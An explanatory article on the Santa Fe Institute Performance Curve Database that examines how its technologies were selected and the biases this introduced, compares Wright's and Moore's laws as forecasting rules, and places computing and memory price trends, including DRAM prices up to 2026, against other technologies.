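# The Santa Fe Institute Performance Curve Database as a reference class for computing and AI trends

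## What the database contains and how its technologies were chosen

The Performance Curve Database contains historical records of the costs and production volumes of technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer, milk and bulk chemicals. Béla Nagy, J. Doyne Farmer, Jessika Trancik and others assembled it at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre in New Mexico, and had it online by April 2011. It can help forecasters estimate how fast technologies usually improve and how steady their trends are.

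One way to predict a new case is to use a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened across that class. Someone who wants to know whether a new material will halve in price within ten years can start by counting how many older materials did. But the count is only as reliable as the set of cases, and the people who built this database included more or less whatever they could find.

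The researchers compared technologies by unit cost, the inflation-adjusted cost or price of one unit, such as a transistor or a pound of polyethylene. The comparison makes sense only if the unit is a functional unit, one that keeps the same meaning and usefulness over the years studied. They measured progress by the improvement rate, the yearly fall in the natural logarithm of unit cost. A rate of *r* multiplies cost by e^(−*r*) each year, so a rate of 0.10 means a fall of about 9.5% a year, and a rate of 0.50 means a fall of about 39%. Rates can be compared across products measured in different units because switching units, say from pounds to tonnes, changes every cost in a series by the same factor and leaves the rate unchanged.

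Volatility measures how unsteady a technology's improvement is. It is the standard deviation of the yearly changes in log cost. A technology with an improvement rate of 0.10 and a volatility of 0.02 gets cheaper practically every year. With the same rate and a volatility of 0.20, it gets more expensive in about three years out of ten, if the changes follow a bell curve.

### What a record holds, and where to find the data

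A cost record gives the unit cost in inflation-adjusted dollars and the quantity the industry produced each year. Adding up the quantities gives cumulative production, the total number of units made by a given date. Researchers need this total to test Wright's law, the hypothesis that unit cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. Testing the general form of Moore's law, in which unit cost falls exponentially with time, requires only unit costs and their dates.

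The database also holds six series that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee collected for a 2006 paper. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) reanalysed them in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* and posted the data on the database's website, with funding from the US National Science Foundation and Boeing. The series measure functional performance, or how much of a task a machine can do. Three track information stored per unit of volume, bandwidth, and calculations per second, and the other three track the same measures while accounting for cost. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The calculation series run from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes to supercomputers, a longer span than any series of transistor prices could cover. However, they include only machines that set a record for performance, while the database's cost series generally follow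 what an industry charged or spent across its output.

As of 2026, readers can download the cost data from Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023). The figures run from 1929 to 2013. The site's editors chose the units to suit a chart, which does not affect improvement rates. The file does not include production data. Our World in Data's *Learning curves* links to the public data and code of a later study that covers both costs and production for 51 technologies.

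### How a technology got in

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used 62 technologies from the database to compare forecasting rules. They accepted a series if it kept a functional unit throughout and had both cost (or price) and production figures for at least ten years with no gaps. They searched research articles, government reports and market research, and kept everything that met these conditions because a small set would not have given statistically significant results. Trancik told MIT News that data for testing such rules "is hard to come by", which partly explains why they were not more selective. The series ran from 10 to 39 years.

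Few products keep a stable functional unit. Electricity comes close, since a kilowatt-hour does the same work in any decade. But Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, point out that some of the money spent on coal and nuclear power went into making them cleaner and safer, which looks like a lack of progress in a cost series. Later television sets were much better than early ones, but the price per set doesn't capture the improvement. Transistors have the same problem. Nagy and colleagues concede that a transistor inside a modern chip may perform quite differently from an earlier stand-alone one. They used unit cost anyway because it let them compare many technologies, and argued that such a crude measure makes any regularity in the data more surprising. Farmer and Lafond say that adjusting every unit would take a prohibitive amount of work, and that throwing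 out every questionable series would leave them with little data.

Errors of this kind mostly understate the rate of progress. Using prices in place of costs can cause errors in either direction. The record often contains prices because nobody published the costs, and prices diverge from costs when, for example, a firm sells below cost at first to win a market.

Papers that draw on the database report different numbers of technologies, mostly because they selected them differently. Farmer and Lafond started from the database behind the 2013 test and kept one series wherever they found two for the same technology. They added a few series from other sources, such as the cost of sequencing a human-size genome, for a total of 66. They then ran a one-sided t-test on the yearly changes in each series and dropped 13 technologies whose improvement they could not distinguish from zero at the 10% level,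 leaving 53. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, also needed production data. From the 53, they removed DNA sequencing, which had no production figures, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. This left 51, although their published list also has ethylene glycol in place of concentrating solar power.

The t-test selects for steady series as well as fast ones. Brazilian ethanol improved at about 0.05 a year but failed, because its price swung so much that the trend could have been luck. Carbon black, a pigment and tyre filler, improved at only 0.01 a year but passed. The 53 are therefore probably less volatile as a group than the 66, and using them to judge how reliable trends are requires allowing for that. The effect on typical speed is small. In the rates Farmer and Lafond list, the median is about 0.07 a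 year among the 53 and about 0.06 among all 66.

### A sample full of chemicals

Counting Farmer and Lafond's series by the sectors they assigned shows how lopsided the collection is.

| Sector | Among the 66 | Among the 53 | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 39 | ethylene, PVC, aluminium |
| Energy | 10 | 4 | solar modules, wind turbines, crude oil |
| Hardware | 4 | 4 | transistors, DRAM memory, hard disks, laser diodes |
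| Consumer goods | 4 | 3 | cars, black-and-white televisions |
| Food | 4 | 2 | US milk, Japanese beer |
| Genomics | 1 | 1 | DNA sequencing |

Chemicals make up nearly two-thirds of the 66 technologies and almost three-quarters of the 53 that passed the t-test. The test removed six of the ten energy series. The list includes no software, batteries or aircraft.

Many of the chemical series stop at about the same date because they come from one book, which the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The firm was then promoting the idea that costs fall predictably with experience, so it had a reason to collect cases where they did. The 43 chemicals also provide much less information than 43 independent examples would, because several are ingredients of others. Ethylene is used to make polyethylene, vinyl chloride to make PVC, and styrene to make polystyrene, so a cheaper process or feedstock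 for the ingredient also lowers the cost of the product. The book came out a year before the 1973 oil shock, so its series can't show what happened to these trends when feedstock prices jumped.

Some duplicates also seem to remain. Low-density polyethylene appears twice in the list of 66, under slightly different names, and so do aluminium and magnesium. Whether magnesium counts as an improving technology depends on which series a researcher finds. One covers 40 years, improves at 0.04 a year and is among the 53. The other covers 19 years, shows practically no improvement and is among the 13 that failed.

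Lafond and colleagues say their data are likely to have "a strong sample bias". The database grew out of published experience curves, and people tend to draw an experience curve for a product when its cost is falling. Flat prices are common outside that literature. Our World in Data says the prices of bicycles and fridges do not fall exponentially as production grows, and that most technologies are like them. Farmer and Lafond mention separate work on more than a hundred minerals, none of which changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend in 150 years. A median of 0.06 or 0.07 a year is therefore likely to be too high for technologies in general, even if it is accurate for those that attracted this kind of study.

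### Nordhaus's objection

William Nordhaus, a Yale economist whose formula was among the six in the 2013 test, had a related worry that "history is written only about the victors" (Ball 2013, *Moore's law is not just for computers*). A technology that fails in the market leaves no ten-year run of costs and production, so it never enters the data. Scientific American's reprint of Ball's *Nature* story, *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, adds that the laws therefore cannot predict the path of very young technologies.

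A technology did not have to get cheaper to enter the database. Thirteen of the 66, about one in five, survived but show no significant improvement, including corn, motor gasoline and crude oil. US nuclear electricity became more expensive, by an average of about 14% a year over a 20-year record. But Farmer and Lafond removed all 13 before testing any forecasts, and they used each technology's complete series to decide which ones to remove. A forecaster partway through that history could not have known which technologies they would remove.

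Nagy and colleagues defend their sample by arguing that pooling many independent data sets helps to make the biases in the database random, so that they matter less to the overall result. This works for measurement errors, which can push one series up and another down, but not for survivorship, which pushes every series the same way. A sample of a thousand surviving technologies would therefore be as biased as one of sixty-two. The argument also assumes that the data sets are independent, so the overlap among the chemicals weakens it further.

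Farmer and Lafond also checked whether their results depended on particular technologies. They drew 26 of the 53 at random, measured how forecast errors grew with the forecast horizon (how many years ahead the forecast was made), and repeated this 10,000 times. The errors still grew in the same way, which is decent evidence that the findings don't depend on a few technologies. But every sample came from the same set of technologies that had survived and improved, so this check can't show whether the results would change if failed technologies were included.

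Farmer and Lafond's handling of trend breaks is a better reply. Some technologies in the set changed course partway through, and solar modules strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s. Farmer and Lafond did not model these breaks or remove them, so the breaks contribute to the reported forecast errors. The historical errors therefore reflect some of the risk that a surviving technology's trend will suddenly bend, at least for the kinds of break in the record.

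The objection still holds only for technologies that never became industries, which the ten-year rule excludes. The database also has few technologies in decline. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their data, and production grows in all 51 series of the later study. The database can help estimate how fast a product will get cheaper once its production has been growing for a decade, but not how likely a new technology is to get that far.

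## The 2013 test of Wright's law against Moore's law

Someone forecasting the cost of a growing industry's product could assume that cost falls steadily over time, or that it falls because the industry keeps making more. Nagy and colleagues compared six formulas that make different assumptions about what cost depends on. In the three simplest, *y* is unit cost, *t* is time in years, *q* is annual production and *x* is cumulative production. The other letters are constants that the researchers fitted separately to each technology.

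- Moore's law: *y* = *B*e^(−*mt*). Cost falls at the same rate every year, however much the industry makes.
- Wright's law: *y* = *Bx*^(−*w*). Cost depends on cumulative production, and the usual explanation is that people learn by doing. Theodore Wright proposed this for aircraft in 1936.
- Goddard's law: *y* = *Bq*^(−*s*). Cost depends only on how much the industry makes that year, so all the savings come from economies of scale.

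The other three are variations on these. Lagged Wright excludes the current year's output from cumulative production. The Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen formula, from a 2000 study of a large chemical producer, combines annual production with earlier cumulative production. Nordhaus's formula combines cumulative production with time.

### How the test worked

The researchers tested the formulas by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date with only the data available then. For a series running from 1960 to 1985, they would start at, say, 1970, fit each formula by least squares to the earlier years, and forecast the cost in every later year. Then they would repeat this from 1971. The error was the logarithm of the actual cost minus the logarithm of the forecast, so a forecast of double the true cost counted as much as a forecast of half.

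Wright's law had an advantage in this test. It predicts cost from cumulative production, and its forecasts used the production that actually occurred. Someone using it to predict future costs would have to forecast production too, while Moore's law needs only a date.

The researchers had 7,549 forecast errors for each of five formulas, 37,745 in total. These contain much less information than the same number of independent errors would. Forecasts of 1980 costs made in 1970 and in 1971 share nearly all their data and will tend to miss in the same direction. A 39-year series also supplies at least 15 times as many pairs of dates as a 10-year one. Nagy and colleagues therefore used a statistical model that allowed for correlated errors and for some technologies being harder to forecast than others.

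In that model, the square root of the absolute log error grows in a straight line with the forecast horizon:

√|error| = *a* + *b* × (years ahead)

They tried a family of power transformations and chose the square root because it made the straight line fit best. The intercept *a* is above zero because a fitted trend usually misses the latest observation, so a forecast starts out somewhat wrong. They could have started each forecast from the last known cost, as Farmer and Lafond later did, but they kept to the traditional way of using these formulas, which they found gave more stable errors.

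### How large the errors were

The intercepts ranged from 0.16 to 0.19 and the slopes from 0.024 to 0.028 a year. Converting these to ordinary factors requires knowing the base of the logarithm. Nagy and colleagues read an error of 0.5 as a forecast about three times too high, which is correct for base 10. With natural logarithms, the factor would be about 1.6.

With an intercept of 0.17 and a slope of 0.025, the line reaches 0.42 at ten years. Squaring that gives a log error of about 0.18, or a factor of 1.5. At twenty years the line reaches 0.67 and the factor is about 2.8. A ten-year forecast is useful for a typical product, but not precise. A technology improving at 0.07 a year, about the median for the database, halves its cost in ten years. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.5, the real cost will be either a third or three-quarters of the starting cost.

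Wright's law did best, by a small margin. The errors of Moore's law grew slightly faster, but the difference was only borderline statistically significant. Nagy and colleagues expected the gap to widen over longer periods, partly because long computing records show progress speeding up. Goddard's law was significantly worse at short horizons. The Sinclair-Klepper-Cohen formula was worse at long ones, probably because its extra constant let it fit noise.

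The 2013 study had already dropped Nordhaus's formula, which fitted past data well but produced large, erratic errors outside the years used for fitting. The formula attributes falling costs to both time and cumulative production. These usually rise together, so a short record can't show how much each contributes. The fit may give one a huge effect and the other a huge opposite effect, which cancel out in the years used for fitting but not necessarily afterwards.

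Nagy and colleagues took the respectable performance of Goddard's law as a sign that economies of scale matter. This is weak evidence, because when production grows at a steady rate, each year's output is a fixed share of the cumulative total, so Goddard's law and Wright's law make practically the same forecasts. Data from industries with shrinking output would distinguish the two laws, but the database has few such industries.

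Differences in forecast error between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws. Beer, sodium, refined cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. Changing only the intercept, from the lowest to the highest among the five laws, moves the typical ten-year error from a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6. Doing the same across technologies moves it from about 1.3 to 2.2. A forecaster therefore gains more from learning how erratic a product has been than from choosing between Wright's law and Moore's law.

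### The forecast for solar power

Nagy and colleagues also used Moore's law and solar data from 1977 to 2009 to forecast future costs. They expected electricity from home-scale solar systems to cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. These ranges show the expected size of the error and are not confidence limits, so a result outside them would not be very surprising. Coal power then cost about 5 cents at the plant, so the 2030 range ran from less than a tenth of that to more than double.

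Solar costs had recently risen, partly because materials had become more expensive. The fitted trend did not account for this rise and put the next year's cost well below the latest figure. According to the paper, industry experts expected the rise to be temporary.

Later module prices support the trend behind the forecast. According to Our World in Data, the price of a solar module fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, an average fall of about 0.13 a year in log terms. The forecast for 2020 to 2030 implies a fall of about 0.11 a year. The average to 2019 includes the years when prices rose, which suggests that they interrupted the trend only temporarily.

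But module prices can't confirm the 6-cent figure for 2020, because the cost of home solar electricity also includes inverters, installation and finance, which may not fall as fast. A correct forecast for one technology would also be weak evidence for the method, especially with a range this wide.

### Why the two laws nearly tied

Erin Baker, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts who was not involved in the study, told MIT News that the near-tie was "surprising and useful". Devendra Sahal had already shown in 1979 how it could come about. Suppose cost falls at rate *m* and cumulative production grows at rate *g*:

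*y* = *B*e^(−*mt*) and *x* = *A*e^(*gt*)

The second equation gives *t* = ln(*x*/*A*)/*g*. Putting this into the first gives:

*y* = *B*(*x*/*A*)^(−*m*/*g*)

This is Wright's law with exponent *w* = *m*/*g*. If both trends are exponential, then, the two laws describe the same data equally well.

For example, if *m* is 0.10 and *g* is 0.30, the exponent is one-third, and each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^(−1/3), or 0.79, a fall of about 21%. Cumulative production doubles every 2.3 years, and improvement at 0.10 a year over that time produces the same fall.

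If cumulative production starts growing twice as fast, at 0.60 a year, the two laws predict different costs. Under Wright's law the exponent stays at one-third, so cost falls at 0.20 a year and after ten years is 14% of its starting level. Under Moore's law cost keeps falling at its old rate and after ten years is 37% of its starting level. To find out which law is right, researchers need industries whose production growth changed sharply, and the 2013 database didn't have enough of them.

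Production in the database grew roughly exponentially in almost every case, although some of the fits were poor. When Nagy and colleagues measured Wright's exponent directly, it was close to *m*/*g* for most technologies. Lafond and colleagues found the same with 51 products. For solar modules, *m*/*g* and the measured exponent are both 0.38. The match is worse for laser diodes, whose production growth was very erratic. Their *m*/*g* is 0.36 and their measured exponent is 0.27.

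Lafond and colleagues also repeated the comparison using yearly changes in cost and production instead of their levels. They fitted each forecast to only five yearly changes and predicted costs up to 20 years ahead. Wright's law was again slightly more accurate, mostly at the longest horizons, where they had few forecasts. Forecasts from the two laws usually missed in the same direction and by similar amounts. A 2008 comparison by S. Alberth had found Wright's law much more accurate, but Lafond and colleagues could not reproduce such a large advantage, even though they also used the true future production in their Wright's law forecasts.

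More data of the same kind would not help much to tell the two laws apart, because cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out fluctuations in annual output. By Lafond and colleagues' approximation, if production grows at 0.10 a year, the growth of cumulative production fluctuates less than a quarter as much as the growth of annual production. Even in an industry with good and bad years, cumulative production therefore grows at a nearly constant rate, which makes its effect hard to distinguish from that of time.

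### Does making more of something make it cheaper?

The choice between the two laws hardly affects a forecast that assumes business as usual, but it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new product to bring its cost down. A good fit to Wright's law doesn't show that the subsidy would work, because lower prices also lead people to buy more.

Nordhaus uses a simple model to show that costs can fit Wright's law without any learning by doing. Suppose that production has no effect on cost, and cost falls at 0.10 a year for other reasons. Demand grows at 0.20 a year on its own, and each 1% fall in price adds 1% to sales. Production then grows at 0.30 a year. A researcher who plots cost against cumulative production will find that cost falls 21% per doubling, as in the earlier example.

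Some studies find large improvements without much production. *Rapid improvements with no commercial production* (Funk and Magee, 2015) examined technologies before they reached the market. According to Funk's later article in Issues in Science and Technology, *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, the study covered 13 technologies, and new materials enabled most of the rapid improvements in organic transistors, quantum-dot displays and quantum computers. This is good evidence that commercial production isn't necessary for progress, but it doesn't show whether production lowers costs once a factory is running.

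*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) compared 28 areas of technology. Performance followed an exponential trend over time fairly well in all 28, but in nine it was only weakly related to the number of patents. This favours time over patents as a predictor, but it is only indirect evidence against Wright's law, which concerns production. The study had production data for just one area, integrated circuits.

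Evidence from LED manufacturing suggests the opposite. Inside Lighting (2025), a trade publication, reported on a study of LED costs, which fell by 95.5% over 17 years. The study attributes most of the fall to better manufacturing yields and economies of scale, and credits research mainly with improving the quality of the light. This breakdown helps identify where the savings came from, but it can't show how much costs would have fallen if companies had made fewer LEDs.

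The best test so far comes from the Second World War, when the US government bought weapons according to military need. In March 1942 the War Production Board issued three criteria for placing contracts. Speed of delivery came first, and price was not among them (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer 2020, *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*). Lower costs therefore explain little of the growth in production. Output also rose, levelled off and fell, which made it easier to separate the effect of production from that of time. Ford's production of its M-20 armoured car peaked at 400 a month in September 1943 and fell sharply by the following spring, but the labour needed per car kept falling.

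The researchers used three sets of data and estimated the effects of cumulative production and time together.

| Wartime data | Measure of cost | Fall per doubling of cumulative production | Share of the decline due to the time trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | Labour hours per unit | 14% | 33% |
| 523 military products | Unit cost at two dates | 4% | 60% |
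| 7 categories of military purchases | Contract price index | 7% | 54% |

The journal article *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022) and its earlier working paper both conclude that experience and the time trend contributed roughly equally to the fall in prices. Our World in Data cites the working paper as showing that experience drove prices down, but omits the time trend's contribution.

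The equal split is only approximate. Time and cumulative production were still fairly closely correlated, at 0.59 to 0.86, although Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer note that studies of the chemical industry have found correlations above 0.9. The contract data are the weakest of the three, because neither effect is statistically significant when the main estimate includes both, and the effect of experience disappears if each category can have its own time trend.

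The meaning of the time trend is also unclear. In the labour data it amounts to about 0.26 a year, much faster than most technologies in the Performance Curve Database improved in total. Some of it may reflect new machinery and research that the war effort paid for. In that case, wartime demand did more to lower costs than the equal split suggests.

If the split is right, 0.05 of the 0.10 yearly improvement in the earlier example would come with time and 0.05 from production. Doubling the growth rate of cumulative production would then raise the improvement rate to 0.15 a year. After ten years, cost would be 22% of its starting level, between the 37% predicted by Moore's law and the 14% predicted by Wright's. But the effect of experience varied widely between wartime products, so the average may be a poor guide to any one of them.

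## Where computing stands among other technologies

A forecaster with no reason to expect a sudden change in production can start from a technology's past rate of improvement. These rates vary greatly between technologies. The table shows ten of the 53 improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's list, from fastest to slowest.

| Technology | Improvement rate | Yearly fall in cost | Years to halve | Volatility | Years of data |
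|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 0.84 | 57% | 0.8 | 0.83 | 13 |
| Hard disks | 0.58 | 44% | 1.2 | 0.32 | 20 |
| Transistors | 0.50 | 39% | 1.4 | 0.24 | 38 |
| DRAM memory | 0.45 | 36% | 1.5 | 0.38 | 37 |
| Laser diodes | 0.36 | 30% | 1.9 | 0.29 | 13 |
| Polyester fibre | 0.12 | 11% | 5.8 | 0.10 | 13 |
| Solar modules | 0.10 | 10% | 6.9 | 0.15 | 34 |
| PVC | 0.07 | 7% | 10 | 0.06 | 23 |
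| US milk | 0.02 | 2% | 35 | 0.02 | 79 |
| Carbon black | 0.01 | 1% | 70 | 0.02 | 9 |

None of the 53 technologies has a rate of cost decline between 0.12 and 0.36. All four hardware series and DNA sequencing are above this gap, and the other 48 are below it. Over ten years, cost halves at the median rate of about 0.07 but falls about 150-fold at the transistor's rate.

The order within the fast group is less certain. Dividing a technology's volatility by the square root of its number of yearly changes gives a rough standard error for its rate. This is about 0.07 for hard disks, 0.04 for transistors and 0.06 for DRAM, a computer's main memory chips. Hard disks may therefore not really have improved faster than transistors, but both clearly improved faster than any chemical.

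Computing has improved unusually fast compared with other technologies in the database, but its exponential trend is common among them. In their 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues found that information technologies are "not special in terms of the functional form" of their progress. Beer and offshore gas pipelines also followed exponential trends, only more slowly. They quoted and disagreed with Bill Gates, who had said that exponential improvement is rare and that information technology had misled people into expecting it elsewhere. Because the database covers products whose costs people chose to study, the finding shows only that exponential trends are common among such products.

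### A random walk with drift

Farmer and Lafond forecast every technology with the same simple model. Each year, the logarithm of cost falls by the technology's improvement rate *r*, plus or minus a random shock:

log cost next year = log cost this year − *r* + shock

Statisticians call this a random walk with drift. If a shortage makes a product 20% more expensive than expected, a trend line like those in the 2013 test predicts that the price will return to its old path. In a random walk, the increase is permanent, and future improvement starts from the higher price. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially over short periods.

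Each forecast extended the latest cost at its average past rate of decline. That average depends only on the first and last costs in the period, because the costs in between cancel out. An unusual cost at either end can therefore distort the forecast.

The forecast can go wrong because new shocks accumulate, and because the estimated rate is itself a little off. If the shocks are independent, the variance of the error in log cost is

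*K*²(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

Here *K* is volatility, *τ* is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the rate. The *τ* term comes from new shocks. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from error in the estimated rate, and it grows as the forecast reaches further ahead and shrinks as the record gets longer. For a ten-year forecast, the bracket is 30 with five yearly changes and about 13 with 36.

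In practice the shocks are not independent, and a year of unusually fast progress tends to precede another. One reason is that the data are often yearly averages, which can create such a pattern even when the underlying price has none. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by carrying a fraction *θ* of each year's shock over into the next year. The variance then becomes *K*²*A*/(1 + *θ*²), where

*A* = −2*θ* + (1 + 2(*m* − 1)*θ*/*m* + *θ*²)(*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

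### How well the model did

Farmer and Lafond tested the model by hindcasting. They used six years of data at a time, which gives five yearly changes, and made every possible forecast up to 20 years ahead, 6,391 in all. They divided each error by the technology's recent volatility so that they could compare errors across products as different as transistors and milk.

The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts. But the squared errors were about twice as large as they would be with independent shocks, and setting *θ* to 0.63 made the model match them. That value is partly a correction factor, since estimates from the individual series average only about 0.25. Farmer and Lafond think *θ* probably differs between technologies, but the series are too short to estimate it reliably for each one.

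Forecasts up to 11 years ahead had no bias distinguishable from chance. Beyond that, costs tended to fall a little more slowly than predicted. The evidence for these longer horizons is thin, because only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year forecast.

Longer series also carry more weight because they supply more forecasts. US milk, with 79 years of data, supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, or about a fifth, while the four hardware series together supply about a sixth. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the overall pattern. The test is therefore good evidence that one model can describe forecast errors across many technologies, but computing contributes a modest part of that evidence.

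### Faster technologies are more volatile

Technologies that improve quickly also have larger shocks. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the 53 technologies:

volatility ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × improvement rate

The line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility, although the five fastest technologies strongly influence the fit. It predicts a volatility of 0.36 for DRAM, close to the actual 0.38. Transistors were much steadier than predicted, at 0.24 instead of 0.40.

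Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, as in finance, or that faster improvement may amplify fluctuations.

Fast-improving technologies are no more likely than slower ones to rise in price in a given year, despite their greater volatility, because their faster progress outweighs the larger shocks. If yearly changes follow a bell curve, a technology with the median rate of improvement and the volatility the line predicts for that rate has about a 17% chance of a price rise in a given year, compared with about 12% for DRAM and about 2% for transistors.

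Higher volatility makes long forecasts much less precise. With 36 yearly changes and a *θ* of 0.63, the 95% range after ten years extends a factor of two either side of the central forecast for the median technology, and a factor of nearly 40 for DRAM.

### Forecasting the price of memory

DRAM has a rate of 0.45, a volatility of 0.38 and 36 yearly changes. For a forecast ten years ahead:

1. The central forecast is a fall of 10 × 0.45 = 4.5 in log cost. Since e^4.5 is 90, the median outcome is a 90-fold fall.
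2. The bracket *τ* + *τ*²/*m* is 10 + 100/36, or 12.8.
3. With *θ* at 0.63, *A* is 32.2. Dividing by 1 + *θ*² gives 23.1, whose square root is 4.8.
4. Multiplying by the volatility gives a standard deviation of 1.83 in log cost.
5. Two standard deviations either side of 4.5 gives 0.85 to 8.15, or a fall of between 2.3-fold and about 3,500-fold.

If the shocks were independent, the range would be 6-fold to 1,400-fold. So even 37 years of data on a technology famous for steady progress leave a wide range of plausible prices a decade later.

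Actual DRAM prices since then have been near the slow end of the range or outside it. *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte*, by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, reports that prices collected by the computer scientist John McCallum fell by about 36% a year from 1957 to 2018. This is a rate of 0.45, the same as in the Performance Curve Database. But from 2010 onwards they fell by only 15% a year, or 12% in a second dataset. These rates, about 0.16 and 0.13, are barely faster than the rate for polyester fibre. At such rates, prices would fall about four- or fivefold in ten years. The model gives roughly a one-in-twenty chance of a result that slow.

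Memory prices then rose. Notebookcheck reports that the average contract price of a standard one-gigabyte DDR4 chip reached $25 in August 2026, 8.6 times its level in June 2016. Newer DDR5 memory also became much more expensive. Tom's Hardware followed a set of DDR5 modules that had once fallen to $100 and cost $599.99 in August 2026.

The increase reversed many years of price declines. Memory cost $20 to $26 per gigabyte in 2008, according to DigiPen's *Cost Comparisons*, a college's list of prices by date. The cheapest 32 gigabytes of DDR5 that Tom's Hardware could find in 2026 cost $379, or about $12 per gigabyte. The price per gigabyte therefore fell about twofold in 18 years, or perhaps threefold after inflation. The same model, started in 2008, would have predicted a 3,300-fold fall, with the low end of its 95% range at about 15-fold. TechSpot reports that the computer scientist Daniel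 Lemire found an even larger reversal, with memory prices per unit back at 2007 levels.

This is a bad miss, but a 95% range should fail for about one technology in twenty, and 2026 is an unusually bad year for the comparison because the recent price rise reflects scarcity far more than the cost of making memory. In November 2026, TechRadar reported estimates from the research firm Counterpoint that third-quarter DRAM revenue had risen 369% in a year while shipments had grown only about 4%. Average revenue per unit shipped had therefore risen about 4.5-fold, though some of that may come from a shift towards the more expensive memory used in AI chips.

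A random walk forecast would start from the 2026 price, which assumes the whole rise is permanent. If the shortage ends and prices fall back, that forecast will be much too high, as it would have been for solar modules during their price rise in the 2000s. Prices do not look likely to fall back quickly. The market researcher TrendForce forecasts smaller increases through 2027, with prices flat or up to 5% higher in each of the last two quarters (EconoTimes, *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter*, 2026).

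The slowdown after 2010 is a bigger problem for the model, because it had already lasted for years when the shortage began. This suggests that the improvement rate itself had changed.

### Do improvement rates stay constant?

Farmer and Lafond's test gives some support for constant rates. If rates drifted quickly, using more old data would eventually make forecasts worse. Instead, forecast errors shrank as Farmer and Lafond lengthened the record from 4 yearly changes to 16, by about as much as the model predicted. But fewer than a third of the series were long enough to test longer records. The median series among the 53 has only 15 years of data, too short to reveal a change that takes half a century. Farmer and Lafond suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only over spans of 50 years or less.

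Over longer spans, computing has sped up. Koh and Magee had fitted a constant exponential rate to each of their six series on storage, bandwidth and calculation. In their 2011 reanalysis, Nagy and colleagues instead fitted a more flexible curve for performance *y*:

*y* = (1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*))^(1/*λ*)

The growth rate of this curve is *β*/(1 + *λ*(*α* + *βt*)). When *λ* is zero, the rate is constant and the curve is exponential. When *λ* is negative, the denominator shrinks over time, so the growth rate rises and the doubling time keeps shortening. This is superexponential growth, which curves upward even on a logarithmic chart.

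The estimate of *λ* was significantly below zero in all six series. Taken literally, the fitted curves reach infinite performance at a definite date. This is physically impossible, so the curves must fail before then. The estimated dates were too uncertain to be informative.

Other curves fitted about as well. One has a constant rate up to some year and a faster one afterwards. It scored better than the accelerating curve in five of the six series, even after a penalty for its extra parameter, but the differences were too small to show which curve is right. Nordhaus had already found such a break in computing speed around the Second World War. The data therefore rule out a single constant rate since the nineteenth century, but not a constant rate since the 1940s. Nagy and colleagues also warn that curves fitted to past data may predict badly. The rival curves were close together in the years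 with data and diverged widely afterwards.

Improvement in individual components has often slowed. In 2014, Muehlhauser and Rieber, in *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, combined the Performance Curve Database with other sources to check popular claims that everything in computing improves exponentially. They cite a textbook account of DRAM in which the capacity of a new chip quadrupled every three years for two decades, doubled every two years from 1998, and then doubled only once between 2006 and 2010. The natural log of capacity therefore rose by about 0.46 a year in the first period, 0.35 in the second and 0.17 in the third. The price of SRAM, a faster kind of memory, fell steeply in the 1980s and more slowly afterwards.

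The decline in hard disk prices slowed more abruptly. Cost per gigabyte had fallen exponentially for about 30 years when floods in Thailand damaged factories in October 2011. Prices rose, then stayed fairly flat until the time of the article. The floods explain the jump well, but they explain the years of flat prices less convincingly, since manufacturers can rebuild factories.

Such pauses are common in other technologies too. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) examined eleven long series, including the fuel efficiency of tractors, the height of buildings and the capacity of optical fibres. It counted 23 periods of progress, averaging 20 years, and 18 plateaus, averaging 21 years. Lasers helped raise the maximum intensity of artificial light by ten orders of magnitude in 16 years, but the record then went unbroken for 19 years.

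These figures are a poor base rate for how often falling costs stall. The author judged the plateaus by eye. Some of the series came from an investigation of sudden jumps in progress, and such series may be unusually likely to have flat stretches before or after the jump. Most of the series measure records, and a record can stand for decades because nobody wants to pay for a longer bridge or a faster car. Still, the average period of progress lasted 20 years, which is longer than most series in the database, so many of those series could fall entirely within one such period.

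### Acceleration over a century, slowdown within a component

Computing as a whole can accelerate even as each technology within it slows down, because engineers replace old technologies with new ones. Suppose one kind of calculating machine improves at a rate of 0.05 a year for 50 years and then stops. A second kind overtakes it, improves at 0.20 a year for 30 years and also stops. A third then improves at 0.45 a year. Although the first two kinds each plateau, the rate of improvement for the best machine available rises from 0.05 to 0.20 to 0.45.

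The six long series chart the best machine available, and the storage series run from punch cards to magnetic and optical disks. DRAM and hard disks, by contrast, are single components.

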